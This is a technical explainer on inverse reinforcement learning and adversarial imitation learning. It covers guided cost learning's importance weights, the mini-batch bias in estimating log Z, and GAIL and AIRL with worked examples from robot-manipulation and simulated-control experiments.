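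Earlier methods typically solved for a policy inside every reward update. Guided cost learning instead updates the cost during a single run of policy search, so the robot's practice runs help train both the policy and the cost. The controller never has to be optimal for the current cost, because the importance weights correct for the difference. Gleave and Toyer note that a few reinforcement learning steps after each cost update can be enough.

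The correction works only for trajectories that q has a reasonable chance of producing. Suppose the arm can carry the plate to the left or right of a glass. These controllers produce Gaussian trajectories, which form a single bundle, so one controller will usually settle on one side. The KL divergence above barely penalises it for ignoring the other side, and the estimate of Z then leaves out half of the good trajectories. Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) warn that such gaps can give the estimate very high variance in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, which also proves that guided cost learning is equivalent to a kind of generative adversarial network. Mixing demonstrations into the samples helps, because demonstrations should have high reward, but it can't supply good trajectories that nobody demonstrated.

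### Samples from earlier controllers

Robot time is expensive, so guided cost learning keeps old samples even though they came from controllers it has since replaced. After k iterations the pool mixes samples from q₁ to q_k. Finn and colleagues calculate every weight with the average of these densities, which they call a fusion distribution:

wⱼ = exp(R_θ(τⱼ)) / [(1/k) Σᵢ qᵢ(τⱼ)].

Dividing each sample's exp(R) by the density of the controller that produced it, instead of by the average density across controllers, would make the weights vary much more. Suppose the first controller produced an unlikely trajectory, with a density of 0.001, and the second has a density of 0.5 for the same trajectory. Dividing by the first density multiplies exp(R) by 1,000. Dividing by the average multiplies it by about 4, which is sensible because the second controller produces that trajectory often.

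Path integral methods had dropped the sampling density q(τ) and used exp(R_θ(τⱼ)) as the weight. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, for example, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) sampled 50 trajectories around a single demonstration and replaced Z with the sum of their exponentials. The average of those exponentials converges to ∫ q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) dτ, which is not Z unless q is uniform. The method therefore fits the expert with a distribution proportional to q(τ) exp(R_θ(τ)) instead of one proportional to exp(R_θ(τ)).

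This error is easy to calculate once the controller has learned the current reward, because q is then proportional to exp(R) and the fitted distribution is proportional to exp(2R). A high-reward trajectory counts twice, because the controller produces it often and its exp(R) is large. The reward that matches the expert is therefore half the correct one. If the expert's movements are Gaussian, a policy trained on this halved reward has the right mean but twice the right variance.

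Finn and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested their algorithm on a simulated point mass. They generated 40 demonstrations from four known Gaussian distributions of trajectories so they could compare the result with the truth. Without importance weights, the learned behaviour had about the right mean but far too much variance. With the weights but no entropy bonus for the controller, the mean was again about right, but there was no variance. The full method came close on both mean and variance. Its KL divergence from the true distribution, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 when the algorithm was given the density of the demonstrations and 273 when it estimated that density by fitting a Gaussian.

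Ignoring q does no harm only when the controller is exactly optimal for the current reward. All the correct weights are then equal, so a plain average over the samples is enough to estimate the gradient. This average leaves out both the exponential and the density q, whereas the path integral methods keep the exponential.

### Pegs, plates and almonds

The main simulated comparison used three tasks: steering a point around obstacles, reaching past obstacles with a three-jointed arm, and inserting a peg into a 10-centimetre-deep hole with a seven-jointed arm. Finn and colleagues generated 20 to 32 demonstrations per task by optimising a known cost, although their appendix gives 40 for the steering task. The cost networks had two hidden layers and 3,000 to 16,000 parameters.

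The guided cost learning paper extended relative entropy IRL and path integral IRL to neural costs for comparison, with samples from either a random controller or one fitted to the demonstrations. Guided cost learning generally handled harder tasks than these older methods. Giving the older methods more samples mostly didn't help, because the extra samples came from the same distribution.

The real-world tasks used a PR2, a two-armed research robot, and people guided its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. The first was to place a plate gently in a particular slot of a dish rack. With a hand-written cost function, the arm moved too aggressively and cracked a plate. The second was to pour almonds from one cup into another, whose position the robot could find only from camera images. The researchers scored pouring by the share of 15 almonds that landed in the target cup, averaged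 over two cup positions.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Guided cost learning, controller trained with the cost | Guided cost learning, finished cost optimised afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, affine | 0% | 0% | not tested |

Relative entropy IRL had the same network and the same two regularisation penalties as guided cost learning, and at least as many samples (100 against 90 for the plate), so the main difference was where the samples came from. A reviewer for the ICML conference, which published the paper, had asked whether policy learning was needed or whether an older method with a neural cost would do as well. On these two tasks, the older method did worse. Another reviewer objected that a network with two hidden layers was hardly deep, and left open whether the gradient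 would work for larger networks.

The affine cost, a quadratic penalty on the raw inputs with no hidden layers, can't easily express that the cup should stay upright until it reaches the target and then tip. The neural cost learned this with the help of visual features from a separately trained network. An attempt to learn costs directly from pixels failed because, according to the researchers, the problem was too underdetermined.

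The last column shows a weakness of the method. For the plate, the finished cost was good enough to train new controllers for other slots, but for pouring, a controller trained from scratch on the finished cost got only 34% of the almonds into the cup. At the same new cup positions, the controller trained alongside the cost got 84.7% in.

Finn and colleagues concluded that on complex tasks their learned costs explain the demonstrations only locally. Training used samples from controllers near the demonstrated motion, so it corrected the cost only there. A new controller starts elsewhere and can fail before it reaches the region where the cost is reliable. They suggested rerunning the whole algorithm for each new cup position, keeping the controller and, if necessary, discarding the cost. They also suspected that samples from a new position improve the cost by revealing failures that the demonstrations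 don't rule out. Rerunning the algorithm can work for pouring almonds into a cup, but it gives up much of the reason for learning a reward.

### A hundred ratios multiplied together

The other difficulty is that each weight applies to a whole trajectory. Up to a constant factor, the weight is the ratio of two trajectory densities. This ratio is a product of one factor per time step, so small mismatches multiply over the trajectory.

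Suppose the ideal policy and the sampling policy choose torques with the same Gaussian noise, but the sampling policy's average torque is off by a tenth of a standard deviation at each of seven joints. The policies match very closely, with a density ratio between 0.74 and 1.26 in about two-thirds of time steps. For Gaussians that differ only in their means, the expected square of the ratio is exp(d²), where d² is the sum of the squared offsets in standard deviations. In this example, d² = 7 × 0.01 = 0.07 per step, so the expected square is 1.07.

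Over 100 steps it becomes exp(7), or about 1,100, while the expected ratio stays at 1. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of samples by 1,100 gives the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative, so the 90 runs in the plate experiment would count as less than a tenth of one sample. The typical trajectory has a ratio of about 0.03, and the 0.4% of trajectories with the largest ratios carry half of the total weight. There is a 69% chance that 90 runs would include none of these.

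The figure is very sensitive to the mismatch and to the length of the task. With half the offset, it falls from 1,100 to 5.8, and the 90 runs are equivalent to about 16. With the original offset and only 10 steps, it is 2. This is why guided cost learning depends so much on keeping the controller close to the current reward, and why it becomes harder for longer tasks. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on guided cost learning, says that earlier deep methods needed several long demonstrations and trajectories sampled over many training iterations.

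When one weight dominates, the gradient can still improve the reward. It raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of one trajectory whose current reward is too high for how rarely it occurs, much like margin methods that compare a demonstration with a single alternative. But it no longer estimates the likelihood gradient with any accuracy, and the dominant trajectory can change abruptly from one update to the next. Gleave and Toyer report that working with entire trajectories also complicates training in the adversarial version of guided cost learning. Its successor compares the expert and the policy one state-action pair at a time, which removes the product over time steps.

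## Mini-batches and an objective that does not split over examples

Mini-batch training suits a loss that is an average over examples, such as the demonstration term of the IRL loss. The other term, log Z, is the logarithm of an average over all the sampled trajectories, and averaging the logarithms of the separate batch averages doesn't give the same number. Finn and colleagues noticed this problem when they developed guided cost learning, but found they could still train on mini-batches.

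### Why small batches underestimate log Z

A batch of n sampled trajectories gives an estimate Ẑ, the mean of their importance weights. The expected value of Ẑ is Z, whatever the batch size. But the logarithm is a concave function, so Jensen's inequality gives

E[log Ẑ] ≤ log E[Ẑ] = log Z,

with equality only if Ẑ is the same for every batch.

Suppose a sampled trajectory has a weight of 1 with probability 0.9 and a weight of 101 with probability 0.1. Then Z = 11 and log Z = 2.40. Estimating log Z from a single sample gives log 1 = 0 nine times out of ten and log 101 = 4.62 otherwise, so the estimates average 0.46.

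| Samples in the batch | Average estimate of log Z | Average share of the downward push that falls on heavy trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 19% |
| 10 | 1.76 | 61% |
| 100 | 2.36 | 91% |
| Exact value | 2.40 | 92% |

The last column matters more for training. The gradient of log Z lowers the reward of sampled trajectories in proportion to their weights, and a trajectory's weight is large when its reward is high relative to how often the policy produces it. Small batches usually contain no trajectories with large weights, so the gradient mostly lowers the reward of ordinary ones. The reward therefore stays too high in regions that the policy rarely visits.

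For example, suppose the expert carries the plate to the left of a glass in 30% of demonstrations, while the sampling policy goes left in 10% of its runs. With two samples per batch, only 19% of batches contain a run to the left. The samples therefore push the left route's reward down by at most 0.19 on average, while the demonstrations push it up by 0.30, so the reward rises forever. With four samples per batch, the reward stops rising, but at a level where the optimal policy would go left 67% of the time.

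This calculation holds the sampling policy fixed. If training also updates the policy as the reward changes, the policy will go left more often, and the extra samples will bring the reward back down. Once the policy is optimal for the current reward, all the weights are equal and the bias is zero.

### Adding the demonstrations to the samples

For each reward update, guided cost learning goes through these steps:

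1. Draw a random batch of b demonstrations from the expert set.
2. Draw a random batch of trajectories from the pool of policy samples.
3. Append the demonstrations to the policy samples, giving N trajectories in total.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss below and update the reward network.

loss = −(1/b) Σᵢ R_θ(τᵢ) + log[(1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ exp(R_θ(τⱼ))]

Here i runs over the b demonstrations, j runs over all N trajectories, and zⱼ is one divided by the density with which the sources together produce trajectory j.

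Without step 3, a flexible network can lower the loss without limit by raising the returns of the demonstrations (sending their cost to minus infinity) while leaving the returns of the policy samples unchanged. The first term of the loss then keeps falling while the second stays the same. Finn and colleagues report that this frequently happened in practice when batches were small.

With step 3, the demonstrations' returns also appear inside the logarithm. Every term in that sum is positive, so dropping the policy samples can only make it smaller:

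log[(1/N) Σⱼ zⱼ exp(R_θ(τⱼ))] ≥ log(b/N) + log[(1/b) Σᵢ zᵢ exp(R_θ(τᵢ))].

The arithmetic mean of positive numbers is at least their geometric mean, so the last logarithm is at least (1/b) Σᵢ [log zᵢ + R_θ(τᵢ)]. Adding the first term of the loss cancels the returns, leaving

loss ≥ log(b/N) + (1/b) Σᵢ log zᵢ.

With the densities held fixed, the right-hand side doesn't depend on θ, so no reward network can push the loss below it.

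With one demonstration and one policy sample of equal density, appending changes how strongly the gradient pushes up the demonstration's return. Without appending, the strength of this push is always 1. With appending, it is 1/(1 + exp(g)), where g is the demonstration's return minus the sample's. The push is 0.5 when the returns are equal and 0.007 when the demonstration leads by 5, so the lead can keep growing, but more and more slowly.

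### The unknown density of the demonstrations

An appended demonstration also needs a weight, which depends on the unknown probability density with which a person produces that trajectory. Finn and colleagues approximated this density with a single Gaussian, which did little harm in their point-mass test, where the true distributions were Gaussian.

Fitting a single Gaussian can do more harm when the demonstrations form separate groups. Suppose the expert passes the glass 5 cm to the left or 5 cm to the right, equally often, with a standard deviation of 1 cm on each side. A single Gaussian fitted to these distances peaks at the glass itself, where no demonstration goes. At the centre of each real group, its density is only about a quarter of the true value. If the policy rarely passes at those distances, the demonstrations get about four times the weight they should. Training compensates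 by making their returns about log 4 ≈ 1.4 too low relative to those of correctly weighted trajectories.

In their later paper on the connection with generative adversarial networks, Finn and colleagues suggest using the current reward model, exp(R_θ(τ))/Z, as the density of the demonstrations. In an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, the weight of a trajectory is then

exp(R_θ(τ)) / [½ exp(R_θ(τ))/Z + ½ q(τ)],

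which can't exceed 2Z. This cap stops a single trajectory from having an enormous weight. Early in training, however, the current model may be a poor description of the expert.

The formula also depends on Z, the quantity it helps to estimate. One solution is to guess Z, compute a new estimate from both sets of data, and repeat. Martino (2026), in *A unifying view of contrastive learning, importance sampling, and bridge sampling*, reviews one such procedure, optimal bridge sampling. For a fixed reward, this procedure gives the same Z as training a classifier to separate the two sets with Z as its only free parameter. The procedure assumes that the demonstrations follow the current model, which is true only once the reward fits them.

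Another loss can be computed from the policy's density q, without the demonstrations' density. Dai and Du describe a ranking version of noise contrastive estimation, a family of methods that fit a model by training it to distinguish data from artificial samples. The ranking version mixes one demonstration with K policy samples and trains the model to identify the demonstration. The loss again contains the logarithm of a sum that includes the demonstration, but every trajectory, even the demonstration, has the weight exp(R_θ(τ))/q(τ).

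This version gives the right answer for the glass even with one demonstration and one policy sample per batch. At the correct reward, a run to the left has weight 0.3/0.1 = 3 and a run to the right has weight 0.7/0.9 = 0.78. The two trajectories take different sides in 34% of batches, and the left one then receives 79% of the downward push. Both go left in another 3% of batches. The downward push on the left route therefore averages 0.34 × 0.79 + 0.03 = 0.30, which exactly balances the upward push from the demonstrations. Each demonstration needs its own sum, however, because putting several into one sum with these weights would count them too heavily.

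### Learning log Z as a parameter

The difficulty with batches disappears if the loss is a sum with one term per example, because the mini-batch gradient is then unbiased at any batch size. A binary classifier that separates demonstrations from policy samples has such a loss. The classifier treats log Z as a trainable parameter, so each batch adjusts the existing value instead of estimating Z from scratch.

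Riou-Durand and Chopin (2018), in *Noise contrastive estimation*, compared the classification loss with the log-of-average loss when each uses all its data at once. If the real data are fixed and the number of artificial samples grows, their estimates both converge to the maximum likelihood estimate, and the difference between the two estimates shrinks faster than their error. If both kinds of data grow in proportion and the artificial samples are independent, the variance of the classification estimate is no higher than that of the log-of-average estimate. The guarantee for classification also requires weaker conditions and holds even when the importance weights have infinite variance.

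They tested this on a three-dimensional Gaussian restricted to positive values, using 1,000 data points and up to 100 times as many artificial samples. Classification had the lower error throughout, and its advantage was largest when the artificial samples were few or came from a poorly chosen distribution. IRL with a few demonstrations and many policy samples is closer to the case where the two losses agree, so the main benefit of classification for IRL may be that it works with small batches. These results also assume a fixed sampling distribution, whereas the policy in IRL keeps changing.

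It is also possible to keep maximum likelihood and remove the logarithm. Senetaire, Jeha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Energy-Based Models by Self-normalising the Likelihood*, use the identity

log Z = min over β of (Z exp(−β) + β − 1).

The minimum is at β = log Z. Training therefore replaces log Z in the loss with the expression in brackets and adjusts β together with the reward weights. Z now appears on its own, not inside a logarithm, so an unbiased estimate of Z gives an unbiased gradient.

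In the earlier example with weights of 1 and 101, the correct value of β is log 11. With β fixed there, a single sample pushes down its own return by its weight divided by 11, which is 9.2 for a heavy trajectory and 0.09 for an ordinary one. Heavy trajectories come up a tenth of the time, so their average push is 0.92, the correct value, but one step in ten is about a hundred times larger than the others. The log-of-average loss never has a total push above 1, so its steps are smaller, but their average is biased.

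Dai and Du warn that the exponential in this loss can overflow and that its estimate has high variance when returns vary widely. They describe how *AmorLIP* (2025), a method for training models that match images with text, deals with this by fitting its estimate of log Z with regression on a logarithmic scale. This makes training more stable but introduces a small bias.

Senetaire and colleagues compared their method with the classification loss on four tasks that predict numbers from images, and their method did better on all four. When both used the same fixed Gaussian as the sampling distribution for counting cells, their method's average log-likelihood was about −2.70, compared with −3.37 for classification. They also varied the number of samples on two of the tasks, and the gains levelled off after 64 samples.

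Their work also provides a way to measure the bias. The log-of-average estimate overestimates the likelihood on average, while the version with β underestimates it unless β is exactly right, so the true value lies between the two. On one dataset with 21 variables, the two figures were −19.22 and −19.20. On another with eight variables, they were 5.73 and 7.74, a gap of about 2 in the log-likelihood. A small gap is good evidence that the bias is small, but a large gap could also come from a poor β. The same check would be useful in IRL, but these experiments did not involve trajectories or a policy being trained.

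A single β is enough only if every trajectory starts in the same state. If the plate starts in different places, each starting state has its own Z, and a second network has to predict log Z from the starting state. Senetaire and colleagues do this for the image tasks, where Z depends on the image.

### Batch size

With a sum over examples, a larger batch only makes the gradient less noisy, but with the log-of-average loss it also changes which reward training converges to. The bias in log Z falls roughly in proportion to 1/n once batches reliably contain some heavy trajectories, and much more slowly before that. In the example, the bias is about 0.04 at 100 samples and would be about 0.02 at 200.

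This makes it risky to save memory by splitting a large batch into several small ones and averaging their gradients. The average matches the large batch's gradient with a classification loss, but with the log-of-average loss, averaging 50 gradients from batches of two samples keeps the bias of a two-sample batch. To avoid this, the program has to compute the weights for all 100 samples before normalising them.

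### Reusing old policy samples

Guided cost learning can reuse old trajectories correctly because it has the density of every earlier controller. Methods that compare individual states and actions can't do this as easily, because they have the probability that an old policy would choose an action in a given state, but not how often the policy reached that state.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) reuses samples from earlier policies without correcting for the change in policy. It keeps past states and actions in a replay buffer and trains its classifier to separate the expert's data from the buffer. It leaves out the importance weights that would make the correction, because the densities are hard to estimate and the weights could make the updates very noisy. The policy learns from the same buffer, using rewards recomputed with the latest classifier each time it draws a sample. The paper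 reports that training without the weights works well in practice.

But the classifier now compares the expert with an average of past policies. Suppose the expert holds the plate above the slot for 30 steps, and the last ten policies held it there for 3, 6, 9, ..., 30 steps. The latest policy matches the expert, so the likelihood gradient for those states should be zero. But the average over the ten policies is 16.5, so replay gives a gradient of +13.5. The reward for staying above the slot keeps rising, and the next policy may stay there too long.

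*Adversarial Imitation Learning via Boosting* (2024) calls this a fundamental problem, because uncorrected replay doesn't guarantee successful imitation when the buffer is far from the current policy. *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) partly remedies it by mixing replayed samples into both the expert's side and the policy's side of the comparison. If 10% of each side comes from the same buffer, the shared part cancels, and the two sides still match when the policy behaves like the expert.

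Using only recent samples also helps. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (Chen, Giammarino and colleagues, 2024) proves that training without importance weights still converges if the number of past policies whose samples it reuses grows more slowly than √K, where K is the number of training iterations. The theorem gives a growth rate, not a specific number of policies to keep.

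The proof depends on small policy updates, which keep recent policies similar, but the updates must still be large enough for the policy to improve. Chen and colleagues find that the benefit of the extra data outweighs the error from using slightly outdated policies. Their main analysis assumes a finite number of states and actions and unlimited demonstrations, so although it supports using a short replay buffer, it doesn't establish how short the buffer should be for a neural reward and twenty recordings.

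### Steps from the same trajectory

The 2,000 steps in the twenty recordings are far from independent examples, because the plate moves little from one step to the next. In the guided cost learning experiments, the controller chose torques 20 times a second.

Riou-Durand and Chopin's analysis allows for correlated artificial samples. The variance of the samples' average includes the covariance between each pair of steps as well as the variance of each step. If neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation falls by another factor of 0.9 with each further step, an average over the 2,000 steps is only as precise as one over a little more than 100 independent samples. The proof that classification has lower variance doesn't cover correlated samples, although Riou-Durand and Chopin expect the result to hold for them too.

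For policy samples, the remedy is to draw each batch from many attempts at placing the plate. A batch of 200 consecutive steps might come from just two attempts, while 200 steps drawn at random from a large pool could come from nearly 200. Shuffling the expert's steps also makes batches more varied, but the expert set still contains only twenty attempts.

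## Training the reward as a classifier of expert and policy behaviour

Adversarial imitation learning trains a classifier, called the discriminator, to tell expert data from policy samples. The policy earns reward for behaviour that the discriminator labels as the expert's.

### The adversarial game

The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images, for example, that a discriminator can't tell from real photographs. In imitation learning, the policy is the generator, and state-action pairs usually take the place of images. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, describes the training loop:

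1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Label these pairs 0 and the expert's pairs 1, shuffle them together and split them into mini-batches.
3. Train the discriminator D(s, a) on the mini-batches for a few passes. The loss is −log D for an expert pair and −log(1 − D) for a policy pair.
4. Hold the discriminator fixed and give the policy a higher reward where D is higher.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, then return to step 1.

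In Santana's illustration, the discriminator scores the expert's behaviour at 0.9 and the policy's at 0.3. A policy update raises the policy's score to 0.7, and retraining the discriminator lowers it to 0.5.

An image GAN trains its generator by backpropagating through the discriminator and into the pixels. This doesn't work for a robot arm loading a dish rack, because its torques also affect later states through contact forces whose gradients aren't available. The policy therefore has to be trained by trial and error, with the discriminator's output as its reward.

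The best possible discriminator has a simple formula. At a pair that the expert visits with frequency ρ_E and the policy with frequency ρ_π, the average loss is −ρ_E log D − ρ_π log(1 − D). Setting its derivative to zero gives

D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π), or equivalently ℓ = log D − log(1 − D) = log(ρ_E / ρ_π).

The network computes the log-odds ℓ, and a final sigmoid function turns it into the probability D. If the expert holds the plate above the slot for 30 steps and the policy does so for 10, D is 0.75 there and ℓ is log 3 ≈ 1.10. The classifier therefore estimates the ratio of the two occupancy measures without estimating either one separately.

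This formula assumes that the two datasets carry equal weight in the loss. Pooling 2,000 expert pairs with 20,000 policy pairs without reweighting them lowers every value of ℓ by log 10 ≈ 2.3. This constant shift in the reward doesn't change the best policy when all episodes have the same length, but it can when their lengths vary.

### A discriminator with the reward inside it

In their paper on GANs and IRL, Finn and colleagues gave the discriminator a structure that makes the game equivalent to guided cost learning. Their discriminator classifies whole trajectories, so its ideal output is p(τ) / (p(τ) + q(τ)), where p is the expert's density and q is the policy's. The algorithm can compute q, which leaves only p to learn. Replacing p with the maximum entropy model gives

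D_θ(τ) = p_θ(τ) / (p_θ(τ) + q(τ)), where p_θ(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z.

The log-odds are then R_θ(τ) − log Z − log q(τ). In code, this is an ordinary classifier that computes the return, adds a trainable bias for −log Z and subtracts log q(τ). For the arm with three possible trajectories, whose returns are 2, 1 and 0, a policy that picks them equally often gives D = 0.67, 0.42 and 0.21. The log-odds are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which differ by the same amounts as the returns.

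To prove the equivalence, write μ for an equal mixture of demonstrations and policy samples, and μ̃(τ) = ½p_θ(τ) + ½q(τ) for the model's estimate of its density. Up to a constant, the discriminator's loss is

log Z − E_expert[R_θ(τ)] − E_q[log q(τ)] + 2 E_μ[log μ̃(τ)].

Setting the derivative with respect to Z to zero gives

Z = E_μ[exp(R_θ(τ)) / μ̃(τ)].

This is guided cost learning's estimate of Z, with the current model used as the density of the demonstrations. Training the bias term therefore estimates Z.

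The derivative of the loss with respect to the reward weights is

−E_expert[∇R_θ(τ)] + E_μ[(p_θ(τ) / μ̃(τ)) ∇R_θ(τ)].

Differentiating guided cost learning's loss with the importance weights held fixed gives the same expression, so both methods make the same update to the reward.

However, this is only an estimate of the likelihood gradient, because μ̃ depends on the current model. Since p_θ/μ̃ equals 2D, each step raises the return of a demonstration with weight 1 − D and lowers the return of a policy sample with weight D. If the policy is optimal for the current reward, D is ½ everywhere, and the step points in the same direction as the likelihood gradient but is half as large.

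The policy's objective also matches. GAN researchers commonly train the generator to minimise either log(1 − D), which gives a weak signal when the discriminator wins easily, or −log D. Finn and colleagues used the sum:

E_q[log(1 − D_θ(τ)) − log D_θ(τ)] = −E_q[R_θ(τ)] + E_q[log q(τ)] + log Z.

Minimising this means maximising return plus entropy, which is how guided cost learning trains its policy.

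Because the formula includes the policy's density q, the best reward no longer depends on the policy. The discriminator is optimal when p_θ = p, whatever q is, whereas an ordinary discriminator has to change whenever the generator does. Finn and colleagues expected this to make training more stable. But whole-trajectory densities still have high variance, which adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) avoids by applying the same form of discriminator to one step at a time.

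### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reached a similar algorithm from another direction. They asked what policy would result from running IRL to completion and then optimising the learned reward, and whether an algorithm could find that policy directly. They worked with costs, c = −r, and allowed any function of state and action. To limit overfitting, they added a convex penalty ψ(c), so that IRL solves

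max over c of { −ψ(c) + min over π of (E_π[c] − H(π)) − E_expert[c] }.

Here E[c] is the expected discounted cost and H is the causal entropy. The solution is a cost function under which the expert does well compared with every other policy.

The objective depends on the policy only through its occupancy measure. It is convex in that measure and concave in the cost, which allows the maximum and minimum to swap places. The inner problem is now to find the cost that makes a given policy look worst compared with the expert:

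ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) = max over c of { Σ (ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ψ(c) }.

Mathematicians call ψ* the convex conjugate of ψ. The policy that results from IRL followed by reinforcement learning therefore minimises

ψ*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π).

Choosing a penalty on costs amounts to choosing how to measure the mismatch between the expert's and the policy's occupancy measures. Ho and Ermon proved this for finite sets of states and actions, then applied the resulting algorithm to continuous ones.

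If ψ is constant, the worst-case cost function gives an infinite penalty to any policy whose occupancy measure differs from the expert's, so the two must match exactly. The costs are then the Lagrange multipliers of the constraints ρ_π(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a). In this sense IRL is the dual of occupancy matching, and an algorithm that solves a full reinforcement learning problem after every cost update is adjusting the multipliers. However, exact matching is a poor goal with twenty recordings, because the expert's measured occupancy is zero at almost every state-action pair.

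ψ can also be zero for linear costs w·φ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1 and infinite for all others. The w that maximises the policy's excess cost over the expert points along the difference in their feature expectations, so ψ* is the length of that difference. This gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with an entropy bonus. If the weights must instead be non-negative and sum to one, ψ* is the excess cost on the feature where it is largest. Both versions work in large environments, but they can fail to imitate the expert if the features don't capture its aims.

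Ho and Ermon's own penalty averages g(c) = −c − log(1 − eᶜ) over the expert's pairs and allows only negative costs, meaning positive rewards. It is lowest when an expert pair has a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69 and rises without limit as that reward approaches zero. For a single pair, the quantity to maximise is

(ρ_π − ρ_E) c − ρ_E g(c) = ρ_π c + ρ_E log(1 − eᶜ).

Substituting c = log(1 − D) turns this into ρ_π log(1 − D) + ρ_E log D, the discriminator's objective, so finding the worst cost is the same as training a classifier. For the best classifier, the objective's value equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, up to a constant. Ho and Ermon define this divergence as the sum of the KL divergences of each measure from the average of the two. It is zero only when the measures are identical.

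Close occupancy measures guarantee similar returns. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) states the bound for rewards between −1 and 1. If the normalised measures of the policy and the expert differ by ε in total, the policy's return is at most ε/(1 − γ) below the expert's. At γ = 0.99, a total difference of 0.02 lowers the return by at most 2, where the highest possible return is 100.

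The guarantee doesn't cover exploitation by other agents. Bergerault and colleagues show that even exact matching can leave a policy highly exploitable if the experts never visit some states, because another agent can steer play into those states, where the demonstrations provide no guidance.

### GAIL and its first experiments

The resulting algorithm is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Each iteration runs the policy, takes one gradient step on the discriminator, and then takes one policy step with the reward −log(1 − D). The policy step uses trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies so that a noisy gradient can't change the policy too much.

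Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, using experts that TRPO had trained on the true cost. Each demonstration consisted of about 50 state-action pairs. Both the policy and the discriminator had two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives average returns for some of the tasks, and higher returns are better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | Feature matching | GAIL | Expert |
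|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | not reported | −67.2 | −4.1 |

On the running and hopping tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance, on a scale where a random policy scores zero. On Humanoid, which has 376 observed variables and 17 action dimensions, GAIL matched the expert with every dataset, while behavioural cloning stayed below 60%. Feature matching did as well as GAIL on Hopper and about as well on three classic control problems, so GAIL's more flexible reward helped mainly on harder tasks.

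Reacher was the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse on average than a random policy, which scored −43.2, though GAIL's results varied widely. Adding an entropy bonus raised GAIL's average to −32.4. With 11 demonstrations, GAIL and behavioural cloning both scored about −6.

The comparison also favoured GAIL because it kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* explains that this subsampling makes imitation harder, and that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL on complete trajectories. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), adversarial methods outperform cloning mostly because they also match how often the expert visits each state, whereas cloning matches only the actions taken there.

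GAIL needs little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment. Four demonstrations contain about 200 state-action pairs, while training used 25 million pairs from the policy on the running tasks and 75 million on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training considerably. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices and found that starting from a cloned policy helped very little. The untrained discriminator and value network usually ruined the cloned policy quickly.

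Later researchers kept the framework but changed parts of it. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes many recent adversarial methods as variations on GAIL.

### From the discriminator's output to a reward

The discriminator outputs a probability D, which can be turned into a reward in several ways. The table shows four of these rewards at three values of D, and the divergence between occupancy measures that each one reduces.

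| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used by GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Jensen–Shannon |
| log D − log(1 − D), used by AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Reverse KL |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | No common name |
| −ℓ exp(ℓ), used by FAIRL | 0.24 | 0 | −19.8 | Forward KL |

All four divergences belong to the family of f-divergences,

D_f(P ‖ Q) = Σ Q f(P/Q),

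where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. An f-divergence also equals the maximum over functions T of E_P[T] − E_Q[f*(T)]. *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective* (2022) gives the best T as f′(P/Q), which a classifier can estimate because it learns the ratio P/Q.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to derive the rewards. With P = ρ_π and Q = ρ_E, the policy reduces the divergence by avoiding state-action pairs where f′(ρ_π/ρ_E) is large, so the reward is −f′(ρ_π/ρ_E). For the reverse KL divergence, f(x) = x log x and the reward is ℓ − 1. For the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the reward is −log(1 − D) − log 2. Standard implementations drop the constants −1 and −log 2. As a result, GAIL, which uses the Jensen–Shannon reward, gives the policy a reward of about 0.69 instead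 of zero for each step at a pair that the expert and the policy visit equally often.

Every f-divergence here is zero when the two measures match, so the choice between them matters only during training or when the policy can't match the expert. In the earlier example, the policy can produce only a single bundle of paths, while the expert passes the glass equally often on either side. The forward KL divergence penalises the policy for leaving out either route, so it favours a wide bundle centred on the glass. The reverse KL divergence penalises the policy for going where the expert doesn't, so it favours picking one side.

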